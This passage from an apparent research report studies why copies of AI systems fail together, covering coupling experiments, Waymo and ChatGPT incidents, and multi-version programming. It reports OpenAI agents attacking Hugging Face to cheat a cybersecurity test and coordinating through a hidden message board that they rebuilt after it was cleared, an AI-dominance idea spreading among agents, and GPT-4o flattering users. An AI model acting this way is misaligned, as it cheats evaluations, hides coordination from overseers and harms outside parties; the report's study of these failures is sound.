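If the shared messages make the replicas more alike, their failures should become more correlated over time. In the earlier example, ρ was 0.52 for replicas that shared only the task and 0.72 for those that also shared the incidental details. If those details came from each replica's history, and the shared messages gradually replaced them with the same details for every replica, ρ would rise from 0.52 towards 0.72. It would not rise in this way for stateless replicas.

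## What does interaction between replicas add?

So far, the replicas have had no contact with one another. When replicas interact, one's failure can cause another's. Interaction can also synchronise replicas that would otherwise drift apart, but it does not always do so, and some identical replicas become less alike. Because replicas can also fail together without contact, an investigator who finds many failed replicas has to work out whether the failure spread or one event affected them all.

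### Channels between replicas

An experimenter can test whether two replicas are coupled by changing one's output and checking whether the other's behavior changes. Shared weights do not count as coupling under this test, because one replica's wrong payment leaves the others' weights unchanged.

Replicas can pass errors to one another through messages, shared files and shared prices. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how small errors can spread through a whole group when agents store unverified claims and reuse them.

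Agents can also affect each other by using up a shared resource. Du (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, gives the example of many assistants, each working for a different user, that call the same rate-limited online service. The assistants exchange no information, but one assistant's requests can leave too little capacity for another. Du also mentions that programs collecting training data overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some offline.

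Shared weights can make communication between replicas more harmful, even though they are not themselves a communication channel. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents running the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so an agent that receives a mistake from another is less likely to notice it.

### Two coupled loops

The clearest mathematical result comes from Jones, who coupled two copies of the loop in which a model reads its own averaged token. At every step, each copy received a mixture of its own averaged token and the other copy's. The mixing, c, is the share that came from the other copy. If A and B are the two states and F is the update of a single loop, the new states are

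(1 − c)F(A) + cF(B) and (1 − c)F(B) + cF(A).

Subtracting one from the other leaves (1 − 2c)(F(A) − F(B)). In a single loop, a small difference grows on average by a factor of e^λ per step, so in the coupled pair it changes by a factor of

e^λ(1 − 2c).

The copies synchronise if this factor is below 1, which for c up to one half means that

c > (1 − e^(−λ))/2.

At one chaotic setting, Jones measured a λ of 0.354 per step for a single loop. The threshold is then about 0.15, so each copy would have to take at least 15% of its input from the other. With a c of 0.10, a small difference would still grow by about 14% per step. With a c of 0.20, it would shrink by about 14% per step and fall below 1% of its initial size in about 30 steps. More mixing does not always help, because at a c of 1 the copies would swap outputs and the difference between them would grow as fast as without coupling.

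Jones tested the formula at three other chaotic settings. To measure how fast a difference between copies grew or shrank, he started them in nearly the same state and reset the distance between them after every step. The measured rates were within 0.051 per step of the predictions, which ranged from +0.44 to −0.82.

The formula was worse at predicting whether a pair would synchronise. The table gives the range in which Jones found each threshold. He counted a pair as synchronised if their states differed by less than one part in a hundred million throughout the last 500 steps.

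| λ of a single loop | Predicted threshold for c | Observed, copies start close | Observed, copies start far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 0.046 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.20–0.22 |
| 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.14–0.16 |
| 0.437 | 0.177 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.18–0.20 |

When the copies started close together, more chaotic loops needed more mixing, as the formula predicts, but two of the three thresholds were clearly higher than predicted. The thresholds also depended on how long Jones ran the loops and how small a difference he counted as zero. When he counted differences of up to one part in a million as zero, the threshold for the most chaotic loop fell to 0.19–0.20.

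One reason is that a synchronised pair can suddenly separate where differences grow faster than average, as the model neurons of Zhou and Kurths did. At the middle setting, where c was 0.105 to 0.115, the copies should have stayed together. Instead, 5 to 10 times in 10,000 steps, their difference rose from about the size of a rounding error to more than one part in a thousand. Jones added no noise, so the differences probably began as rounding errors.

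Coupling made some pairs predictable rather than chaotic, but did not synchronise them. Below the threshold, many settled into a joint cycle of 6 to 12 steps in which the two copies wrote different texts, or the same text at different times. Two pairs did something similar at couplings well above the predicted threshold.

Jones does not apply the threshold to ordinary agents, whose contexts grow. He also did not test one-way or delayed coupling, both of which are common between agents that send messages.

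### Agents on a circle

Ezaki and colleagues tested coupling through text. In each run, 17 agents using the same model had positions on a circle. At each of 100 steps, an agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Each agent also drifted at a slightly different speed. Nobody told the agents to synchronise. The study collected 507,112 valid responses, including those from tests on fixed inputs.

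The agents read one of three descriptions of the same positions. One summarised the broad pattern in six numbers. The other two were histograms showing the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, with each section labelled by its centre in one and by its two ends in the other. Coupling set how far a chosen move carried an agent, 0.08 radians in the weaker condition and 0.15 in the stronger. The table shows how many of six runs ended with the agents closely aligned (an order parameter R of at least 0.9).

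| Description | GPT, weaker coupling | GPT, stronger coupling | Claude, weaker coupling | Claude, stronger coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical summary | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Histogram labelled by centres | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Histogram labelled by ends | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

GPT-5.4 mini agents aligned whenever they read the summary and never when they read a histogram. At the stronger coupling, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents aligned whenever they read a histogram and never when they read the summary. Coupling identical agents therefore does not always synchronise them, even if each can read where all the others are.

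Synchronisation depends on how agents respond to one another. When GPT agents read histograms labelled by ends, their average response to a tight cluster of other agents completed two cycles around the circle. The populations often split into two opposed groups, much as oscillators with Z = sin 2φ do. Claude's response to the summary pushed agents in roughly the right direction, but with a shift of about 38 degrees. Ezaki and colleagues suggest this shift may have prevented alignment, but have not shown that it did.

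The summary contained less information than the two histograms, but that cannot explain all the differences, because GPT's action probabilities differed by 0.29 between the histograms even though both contained the same 24 shares. The average difference between the three descriptions was 0.34, less than the 0.41 that irrelevant text caused in the test described earlier. Putting the summary's numbers in a table changed the probabilities by 0.15 on average, but in more than half of the cases it changed nothing. Ezaki and colleagues measured these effects only on fixed inputs, so nobody knows whether irrelevant text could stop a whole population from aligning.

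For a company, this means that the software that reports one replica's actions to another is part of what couples the replicas. Changing the format of a status report could change how the replicas behave as a group, even if the model and the reported facts stay the same.

### Messages between copies

Receiving messages does not necessarily make a copy resemble the sender. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran two copies of GPT-2, a small 2019 model, for 200 rounds. In some runs, one copy read the other's messages but got no reply to its own. A program sorted the outputs into failed answers, a category called D, and everything else.

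At a very low temperature, a copy running alone produced category D outputs about 4% of the time. When messages went only one way, the sender stayed at that level while the receiver rose to about 25%, so the two identical copies became less alike. When both copies read each other's messages, both produced far more D outputs, so their overall behaviour became similar again.

Li and colleagues then replaced the sender with a recording of a third copy, which had about the same effect on the receiver as a live sender. Giving the receiver more of its own earlier text had almost no effect. The effect therefore required text from another copy, but that copy did not have to react to the receiver. GPT-2 is much weaker than current models and was not trained to follow instructions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them.

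In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) had five GPT-4o agents with different personas estimate a set of probabilities in each of ten rounds. At intervals, an agent received a message containing its own last estimate and the average of the others' estimates. Liu blended each agent's previous estimate with those of the others, then measured how far the agent's new estimate moved from the result. Compared with isolated agents, the movement was about 20% smaller with these messages and 2% smaller without them. When irrelevant text replaced the others' average, the movement was 8% larger.

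Liu concludes that the messages made the agents more alike. However, the measure compares each agent with its own earlier blended estimate, and the message reminded the agent of its own answer. Some of the effect may therefore come from agents repeating themselves, so Liu treats 20% as an upper limit on the other agents' influence. With only three agents, the movement was larger than in isolation, but this estimate comes without a margin of error.

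The effect disappeared as soon as Liu removed the others' estimates from the prompt, and it did not build up from round to round. Coupling can therefore affect replicas that keep no lasting state, but only while the message remains in the context.

### Shared capacity

Agents that compete for capacity can do worse when they all respond sensibly to the same information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. In one test, server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so a perfect split would have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds.

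When GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round, they switched servers together. All 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected then all chose B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups, and the last two jobs were left for a fourth round. When the request counts were hidden, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the groups completed their jobs sooner.

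The agents agreed for two reasons. In the first round, they had not yet affected one another, and they all chose A because they had the same model and nearly the same prompt. From the second round on, their earlier choices affected them through the counts. This coupling led to a series of crowded choices instead of just one.

In another test, nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents learned that a failed server had recovered. The recovered server could take six jobs and the other server could take two. In all 24 runs where the agents knew how the server might recover, all nine chose the recovered server, so six jobs went through when eight could have. Each agent had a two-thirds chance of success there, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to the other server.

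Limited capacity can make failures negatively correlated. If nine agents compete for six places on a server in a fair draw, exactly three fail, so one agent's success makes another's failure slightly more likely. The correlation ρ between any two agents' failures is −1/8. But if the server is crowded on some days and nearly empty on others, failures are more common on the crowded days, and ρ over many days can be positive.

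Ezaki and colleagues also gave the agents numbers without telling them what the numbers were for. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs when each agent in a group had a different number than when they all had the same one. Overall, agents chose each server about as often in both cases, so almost all of the gain came from how their choices combined.

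But differences between agents do not always help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) studied agents that decided separately whether to use a limited resource, without knowing its capacity. It reports that a greater variety of models increased overload when the resource was scarce and reduced it when the resource was plentiful.

### Routers that fell into step

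Computer networks offer an older example of machines that synchronised by accident. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) describes a group of routers at a laboratory in Berkeley. Routers are the devices that direct data through a network, and each of these sent the others an update every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, they were all sending their updates at the same time.

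The routers were coupled because each restarted its timer only after preparing its own update and processing any others that had arrived in the meantime. In Floyd and Jacobson's model, handling one update takes 0.11 seconds. If two routers' timers run out less than 0.11 seconds apart, each router has to handle the other's update as well as its own, so both finish and restart their timers at the same moment.

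A group of five such routers has five updates to handle, so its cycle is about 0.4 seconds longer than a single router's. The group's updates come later and later relative to those of single routers, until they overlap with one router's update and that router joins the group. Larger groups fall behind faster, so they gain new members sooner.

Small random variations in the timers can synchronise the first two routers, while larger variations can break up a synchronised group. Floyd and Jacobson found that the balance between these effects shifts abruptly. Adding a single router can turn a network that is almost never synchronised into one that almost always is. If agents interacted in a similar way, testing a few of them might be no guide to how a larger number would behave.

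To prevent synchronisation, each router can add a random delay to its own timer. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that routers at another site, which took about 0.3 seconds to handle an update, would need at least a second of randomness. A more cautious rule is to draw every interval at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average length.

The random delay is private noise that here works against coupling. The same method could help agents that check a shared queue on a timer or retry a rejected request after a fixed wait. It would spread their requests over time, but it would not correct a mistake that all the requests contain.

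### Spread or a common trigger?

Machines can also act at the same time without affecting one another. Floyd and Jacobson mention hourly peaks in internet traffic, when several users following the same clock fetched the latest weather map.

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes a similar distinction for AI agents that begin to misbehave together. In "agent-agent spread", an idea or behaviour passes from one agent to another. In "environment-agent spread", many agents encounter the same thing, such as a text on a popular website or in a shared code repository, and it affects them all. Although it is called spread, the second is a shared response to one trigger, and no agent has to influence another. The two can combine, for example if one agent wrote the text that the others found.

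In Anderson's main example, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. They used file names in a compromised software system as a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it", and some used attack methods that others had shared. This is good evidence that the board helped agents carry out the attack.

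It is weaker evidence that the board made them willing to attack. Anderson notes that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the board may have reached mainly agents that would have misbehaved anyway. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again. If the agents that rebuilt it had never seen the old one, the same model with the same task came up with the same idea twice, which would point to a common cause.

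Complete agreement is not evidence that the copies communicated, either. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to decide separately whether to take part in a task. GPT-6 Sol took the leading digits of an identifier in its prompt, treated them as a random number and compared it with a threshold, so agents with the same identifier tended to make the same choice, although none knew what the others had decided. If four agents each took part independently with probability one third, they would all agree only 21% of the time.

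The most direct test for spread is to change one agent and watch the rest. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) instructed one of six coding agents to promote an idea to the others through private messages. They counted an agent as converted only if its memory file clearly argued for the idea. The other five had ordinary instructions, so any that adopted the idea almost certainly got it from the messages.

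The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as protecting whales, spread more easily. When the first agent could write to only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea on, the idea seldom reached the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions prevented almost all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. They used an automated search to find persuasive wording, so their results are better evidence about deliberate attacks than about how often ideas spread by accident.

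After an incident, an investigator can repeat the same situation with the channel between replicas closed. Suppose that, with the trigger present, 50% of the replicas fail when they can exchange messages and 30% fail when they cannot. The trigger alone then accounts for 30 percentage points, and the other 20 depend on the channel. Begin and colleagues made a similar comparison when they ran their agents without the market and found nearly the same ρ.

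| Evidence | If there was a common trigger | If the failure spread |
|---|---|---|
| Channel closed, trigger still present | Replicas still fail together | Failures stay where they began |
| One replica made to fail, no trigger | The others are unaffected | Replicas that it can reach begin to fail |
| Order of failures | Follows exposure to the trigger | Follows the links between replicas |
| Arbitrary details in the errors | Traceable to the trigger | Traceable to another replica's output |

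Matching errors are weak evidence of spread between replicas, because two copies can make the same mistake in the same words without either having read the other's output. *From Spark to Fire* (2026), which defines spread as the adoption of an error from text an agent has received, warns that comparing wording can also miss cases where an agent paraphrases the error or relies on it without stating it. Arbitrary details are better evidence. If one replica makes up an invoice number that appears nowhere in the replicas' common input, and others later use it, they probably got it from that replica.

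Records of what each agent read and wrote can show how an error spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the first error and the visible failure. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. But in 26 of the runs, a second fault with a separate cause also contributed. An investigator who has traced one error from replica to replica therefore still has to check whether something else affected them all.

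## Have deployed copies failed together, and what did they share?

Copies of one deployed system have failed together several times, mostly because they shared software and input. During one power cut, driverless cars also delayed one another. None of the documented cases shows synchronisation, although the record for the cars is incomplete. Shared random draws are not known to have contributed to any of the four events in the table.

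| Event | Copies affected | What they shared | Did they affect one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Seven on one day in May, three in November | Driving software, probably also the same closures | Unknown |
| Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | An unknown share of 829 cars | Driving software, dark traffic lights, remote staff | Yes |
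| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | All ChatGPT copies of GPT-4o | Weights | No sign of it |
| Faulty Claude servers, August–September 2025 | Up to 16% of one model's requests in an hour | Server set-up | No sign of it |

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo, the driverless-taxi subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs its own driving software in every car. The cars are therefore similar to copies of one AI model, although the software is not a language model and each car has its own sensors and surroundings.

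On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones marking closed lanes and entered active construction zones on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. A month earlier, in Phoenix, there were five similar events in one day, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo describes both sets of events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

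The report estimates that all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel had the defect, yet it lists only 13 entries, on three days. The shared defect meant that any of the cars could have failed, but for seven to fail on the same day, they also had to encounter closures that the software handled badly.

The report does not include the number of Waymo cars that passed the same closures safely, so nobody can calculate the failure correlation from it. If seven cars reached the closures and all seven entered, the software almost always failed there. If 200 reached them and seven entered, it failed 3.5% of the time, and small differences in traffic or lane position probably determined which cars entered.

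Every affected car had new software by 29 June, but cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had updated the software again on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

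On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited three cars that had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that seemed to be trying to get past a police traffic break. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its cars. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on a remedy on 23 November but reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. The recall covers two generations of the driving system, so the weakness may extend beyond exact copies of one version.

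Accounts differ on whether the three Burlingame cars encountered the same trigger at the same time. KQED describes one closure, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the cars entered on separate occasions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the entries to 5 November, which would put them before the latest update, and quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

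If the cars arrived within minutes of each other, they probably failed on nearly the same input. If they came on different nights, the shared software explains more of the pattern. One car may also have followed another through a gap in the cones, which would count as coupling.

There is no sign that the cars had synchronised before they failed. The cause Waymo gave for the spring events does not depend on where a car had been earlier, so a car could fail at the first closure it reached.

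### Waiting for the same remote staff

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic lights were out from noon, but Waymo reports no notable trouble with them during the first hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than normal, and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

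The dark traffic lights were a shared trigger, but the requests also coupled the cars because they all went to the same group of workers. Suppose the workers can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, the queue stays short. If twelve arrive, it grows by two a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 60 others ahead of it and waits six minutes. A car that would have waited a few seconds on its own now blocks a junction because other cars sent requests too. Du described this kind of coupling through shared capacity in AI assistants.

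The timing supports this explanation. If dark lights alone had stopped the cars, the trouble should have begun around noon, whereas a queue of requests can stay manageable for hours and then back up quickly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement from the days after the power cut, also describes a "concentrated spike" in requests that led to a backlog, and says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut may have spread during the afternoon, and evening traffic may have made the junctions harder to cross, so the timing does not prove that the queue caused the trouble.

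*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) slightly complicates Waymo's account. It describes a Waymo car that was blocking traffic when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge. That car may have stopped for a reason unrelated to the lights.

The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several cars. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog of requests could partly explain why they came so late. In the example above, if new requests fell to eight a minute, the workers would still need half an hour to clear the 60 already waiting.

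The robotaxis also blocked one another on the street. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points to images of this and notes that someone may have to free certain cars before others can move. This is difficult if the remote workers treat each car as a separate problem.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. According to the county transport authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed its responses to both the cars and the hotline.

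Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, almost two for each car. Over 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves up to 64 that may have needed someone to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic or erratic drivers. An investigator could estimate the queue's effect by comparing how long each car waited with how many others were waiting at the time. But Waymo keeps the detailed stop data confidential, so no one can tell from the public record how many of the stops the queue caused.

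Cars on different routes converged in the loose sense that they ended up standing still and waiting. Coupling probably contributed to this, as it did for the routers in Berkeley. However, the workers answered requests separately, so the queue may also have spread out when the cars moved off again. Waymo's published totals cannot show whether the cars' timing became more or less alike.

Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This weakens the coupling, but it also gives every car in the region a new common input. If someone marked the wrong region, all the cars there would receive the same error.

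### One update for every copy

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

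OpenAI has not published how many copies it was running. The closest public measure is ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 500 million according to an OpenAI statement reproduced on the Longterm Wiki. Not all of them will have used GPT-4o during those few days.

The copies failed together mainly because they shared the same weights. The fault needed no common outside event to trigger it, since people were asking the copies about unrelated things. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests and a small user trial had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

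An update can make copies fail together even on unrelated inputs, because it changes every copy's failure rate at about the same time. Fixed weights alone do not have this effect. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 2% of conversations under a normal version and in 20% under a bad one, and a bad version is in use 4% of the time. Two unrelated conversations at the same time then have a failure correlation (ρ) of about 0.05. Even at this low correlation, a million such conversations would count as only about 21 independent ones. Over a long period, nearly all the variation in the overall failure rate would come from whether a bad version was running.

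OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the standing instructions before it had replaced the weights, so the weights alone did not determine the behaviour. Because the copies shared their instructions, one edit could reach all of them, just as the faulty update had.

On 24 April some copies ran the old version and others the new one, and a day later they all ran the new one. That difference disappeared because OpenAI had replaced the old weights, not because the copies had synchronised.

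OpenAI saw cases in which a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Because users' memories differ, this effect could have made copies less alike even while more of them failed. OpenAI's account contains no measurements of how the fault developed over a conversation.

### The same weights on different servers

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. As Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains, the company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers can reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Copies with the same weights can therefore run on different hardware, with different software.

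One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it misrouted 16% of the model's requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). On Google's cloud service the share was below 0.0004%. Another fault corrupted some of Claude's output on Anthropic's own service but did not affect the Amazon and Google services.

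The faults also affected models with different weights. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes a status notice in which Anthropic attributed poor answers from both Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to a single bug. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) later added a third model, Claude Opus 3. Some copies of Sonnet 4 thus failed in the same way as copies of other models, while other copies of Sonnet 4 worked normally. The failing copies shared the way Anthropic served them, which is separate from their weights, their input, their random draws and any channel between them.

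The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. For a user who sent two requests in the worst hour, the chance that both went to a wrong server would have been 2.6% (0.16²) with independent routing and 16% with completely sticky routing. Someone who repeated a question to check the answer could therefore have encountered the same fault twice, even though most copies were working properly.

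Sticky routing kept some users on faulty servers and others on sound ones, which is close to the opposite of synchronisation. The difference between the two groups ended when Anthropic repaired the faults, and there is no sign that it shrank by itself. Anthropic also says it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. If so, the copies, unlike Waymo's cars in the power cut, did not degrade one another by competing for capacity.

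The routing fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September, whereas OpenAI noticed its faulty update within days. This may be partly because Anthropic's faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. A fault in every copy does more damage while it lasts, but may be easier to notice.

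## What makes copies fail more independently?

Copies fail more independently when an operator varies the source of their shared errors, which may be the input data or the model itself. Adding a second model helps little if both models read the same faulty exchange rates. If every copy misreads dates, the problem is in the model, so a second data feed helps little.

| What the copies share | Remedy | Effect on ρ | Main cost |
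|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different models, or other kinds of check | Falls, but usually stays well above 0 | Weaker models may join the group |
| Faulty input | Separate sources | Loses the part due to the faulty source | Extra sources, more false alarms |
| Wording and settings | Private noise | Falls, partly because copies make new mistakes | Accuracy |
| The moment of an update | Staggered updates | Falls between copies on different versions | Good fixes also arrive late |
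| A channel of influence | Fewer or narrower channels | Loses the part due to spread | Copies lose useful information |

### Different designs

Some safety systems run two or more programs that different people wrote for the same task, the kind that Eckhardt and Lee analysed. In the Airbus A310, for example, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

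Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on the same million cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

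In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programmers from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. They fit Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which some inputs are hard for everyone.

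*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests were written by a range of models in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

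Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority of three failed 131 times. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other programs failed about 173 times on average.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used many more tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, and discarded programs that failed a few basic tests. They counted a program or a voting group of programs as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. On this measure, average reliability was 0.88 for a single program and 0.91 for a majority vote of five.

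This was only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. The next table shows how that share depended on what the five programs had in common.

| What varied among the five programs | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model helped far more than changing the prompt. The calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from tests that are hard for every model.

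Adding weaker models to a strong one may lower ρ and still produce worse answers. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS, the strongest model, reached on its own.

Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them contained the same underlying mistake. Programs that fail on different tests may therefore fail together on an untested input.

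A check that does not use a language model may fail more independently. Suppose a simple rule holds every payment if the exchange rate has moved by more than 5% since the previous day. This rule would have stopped all thousand payments at a rate of 10.8.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure how independent a checker is of the system it checks. An experimenter compares how often the checker misses the system's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted by someone else. If it misses 30% of the system's own mistakes and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the checker and the system tend to fail together. A ratio below 1 would be better than independence, and is possible if the checker is strongest where the system is weakest, whereas replicas with separate draws can never have a ρ below 0.

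### Does the provider's name predict independence?

Buying a second model from another company does not reliably provide a different design. Ghanem points out that two vendors may use different training methods and still train on much of the same public text. After allowing for accuracy and type of task, Li and Hai could not establish that models from the same family had more strongly correlated errors than models from different families on bad cases, the ones a committee should reject.

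Tieman and Markou looked for a better guide in the models' writing. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers together, as a computer zips files. If two answers take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns of text. They also adjusted for how often each character occurred, so the measure mainly reflected the order of the characters.

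Models whose texts shared fewer patterns were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten tests. The rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Excess agreement fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

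The measure needs no answer key, so a company could use it to shortlist second models. But a correlation of −0.216 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Before relying on a pair, the company would still have to run both models on its own cases and count how often they fail together.

### What training can achieve

A company could instead train several models itself, perhaps from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when this makes the models less likely to all fail on the same input. Its results concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but the distinction it draws is general.

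Chance affects both which examples end up in the training data and which random numbers the training program uses. If a model fails because of unlucky random numbers, training again on the same data with new random numbers may correct the mistake. If it fails because the data contain no relevant example, every model trained on those data lacks the same information.

Suppose one invoice in a thousand comes from a country with an unusual date format. A random set of 1,000 training invoices has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Training ten models on the same set does not change that chance. The company needs about 4,600 invoices to bring it down to 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that the amount of data must sometimes grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to keep the chance of joint failure on an input below γ.

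Retraining on the same data works best when the random numbers used in training matter much more than the exact sample. Cohen and colleagues use a property called replicability: a replicable training method usually produces the same model from different samples if the random numbers stay the same. With such a method, retraining on the same data with new random numbers works almost as well as also drawing a new sample. The chance that all the models fail on an input then shrinks exponentially with the number of models, if a single model is not too likely to fail on that input.

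Training each model on a separate part of the data also makes the models' mistakes more independent, but each model sees fewer examples and may be less accurate. None of this helps a company that runs copies of one finished model, because every copy has the same weights from a single round of training.

### Separate inputs

Different models can still fail together if they rely on the same faulty evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses groups of AI reviewers that must approve an action, such as deleting a database. It finds the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to get a wrong action approved.

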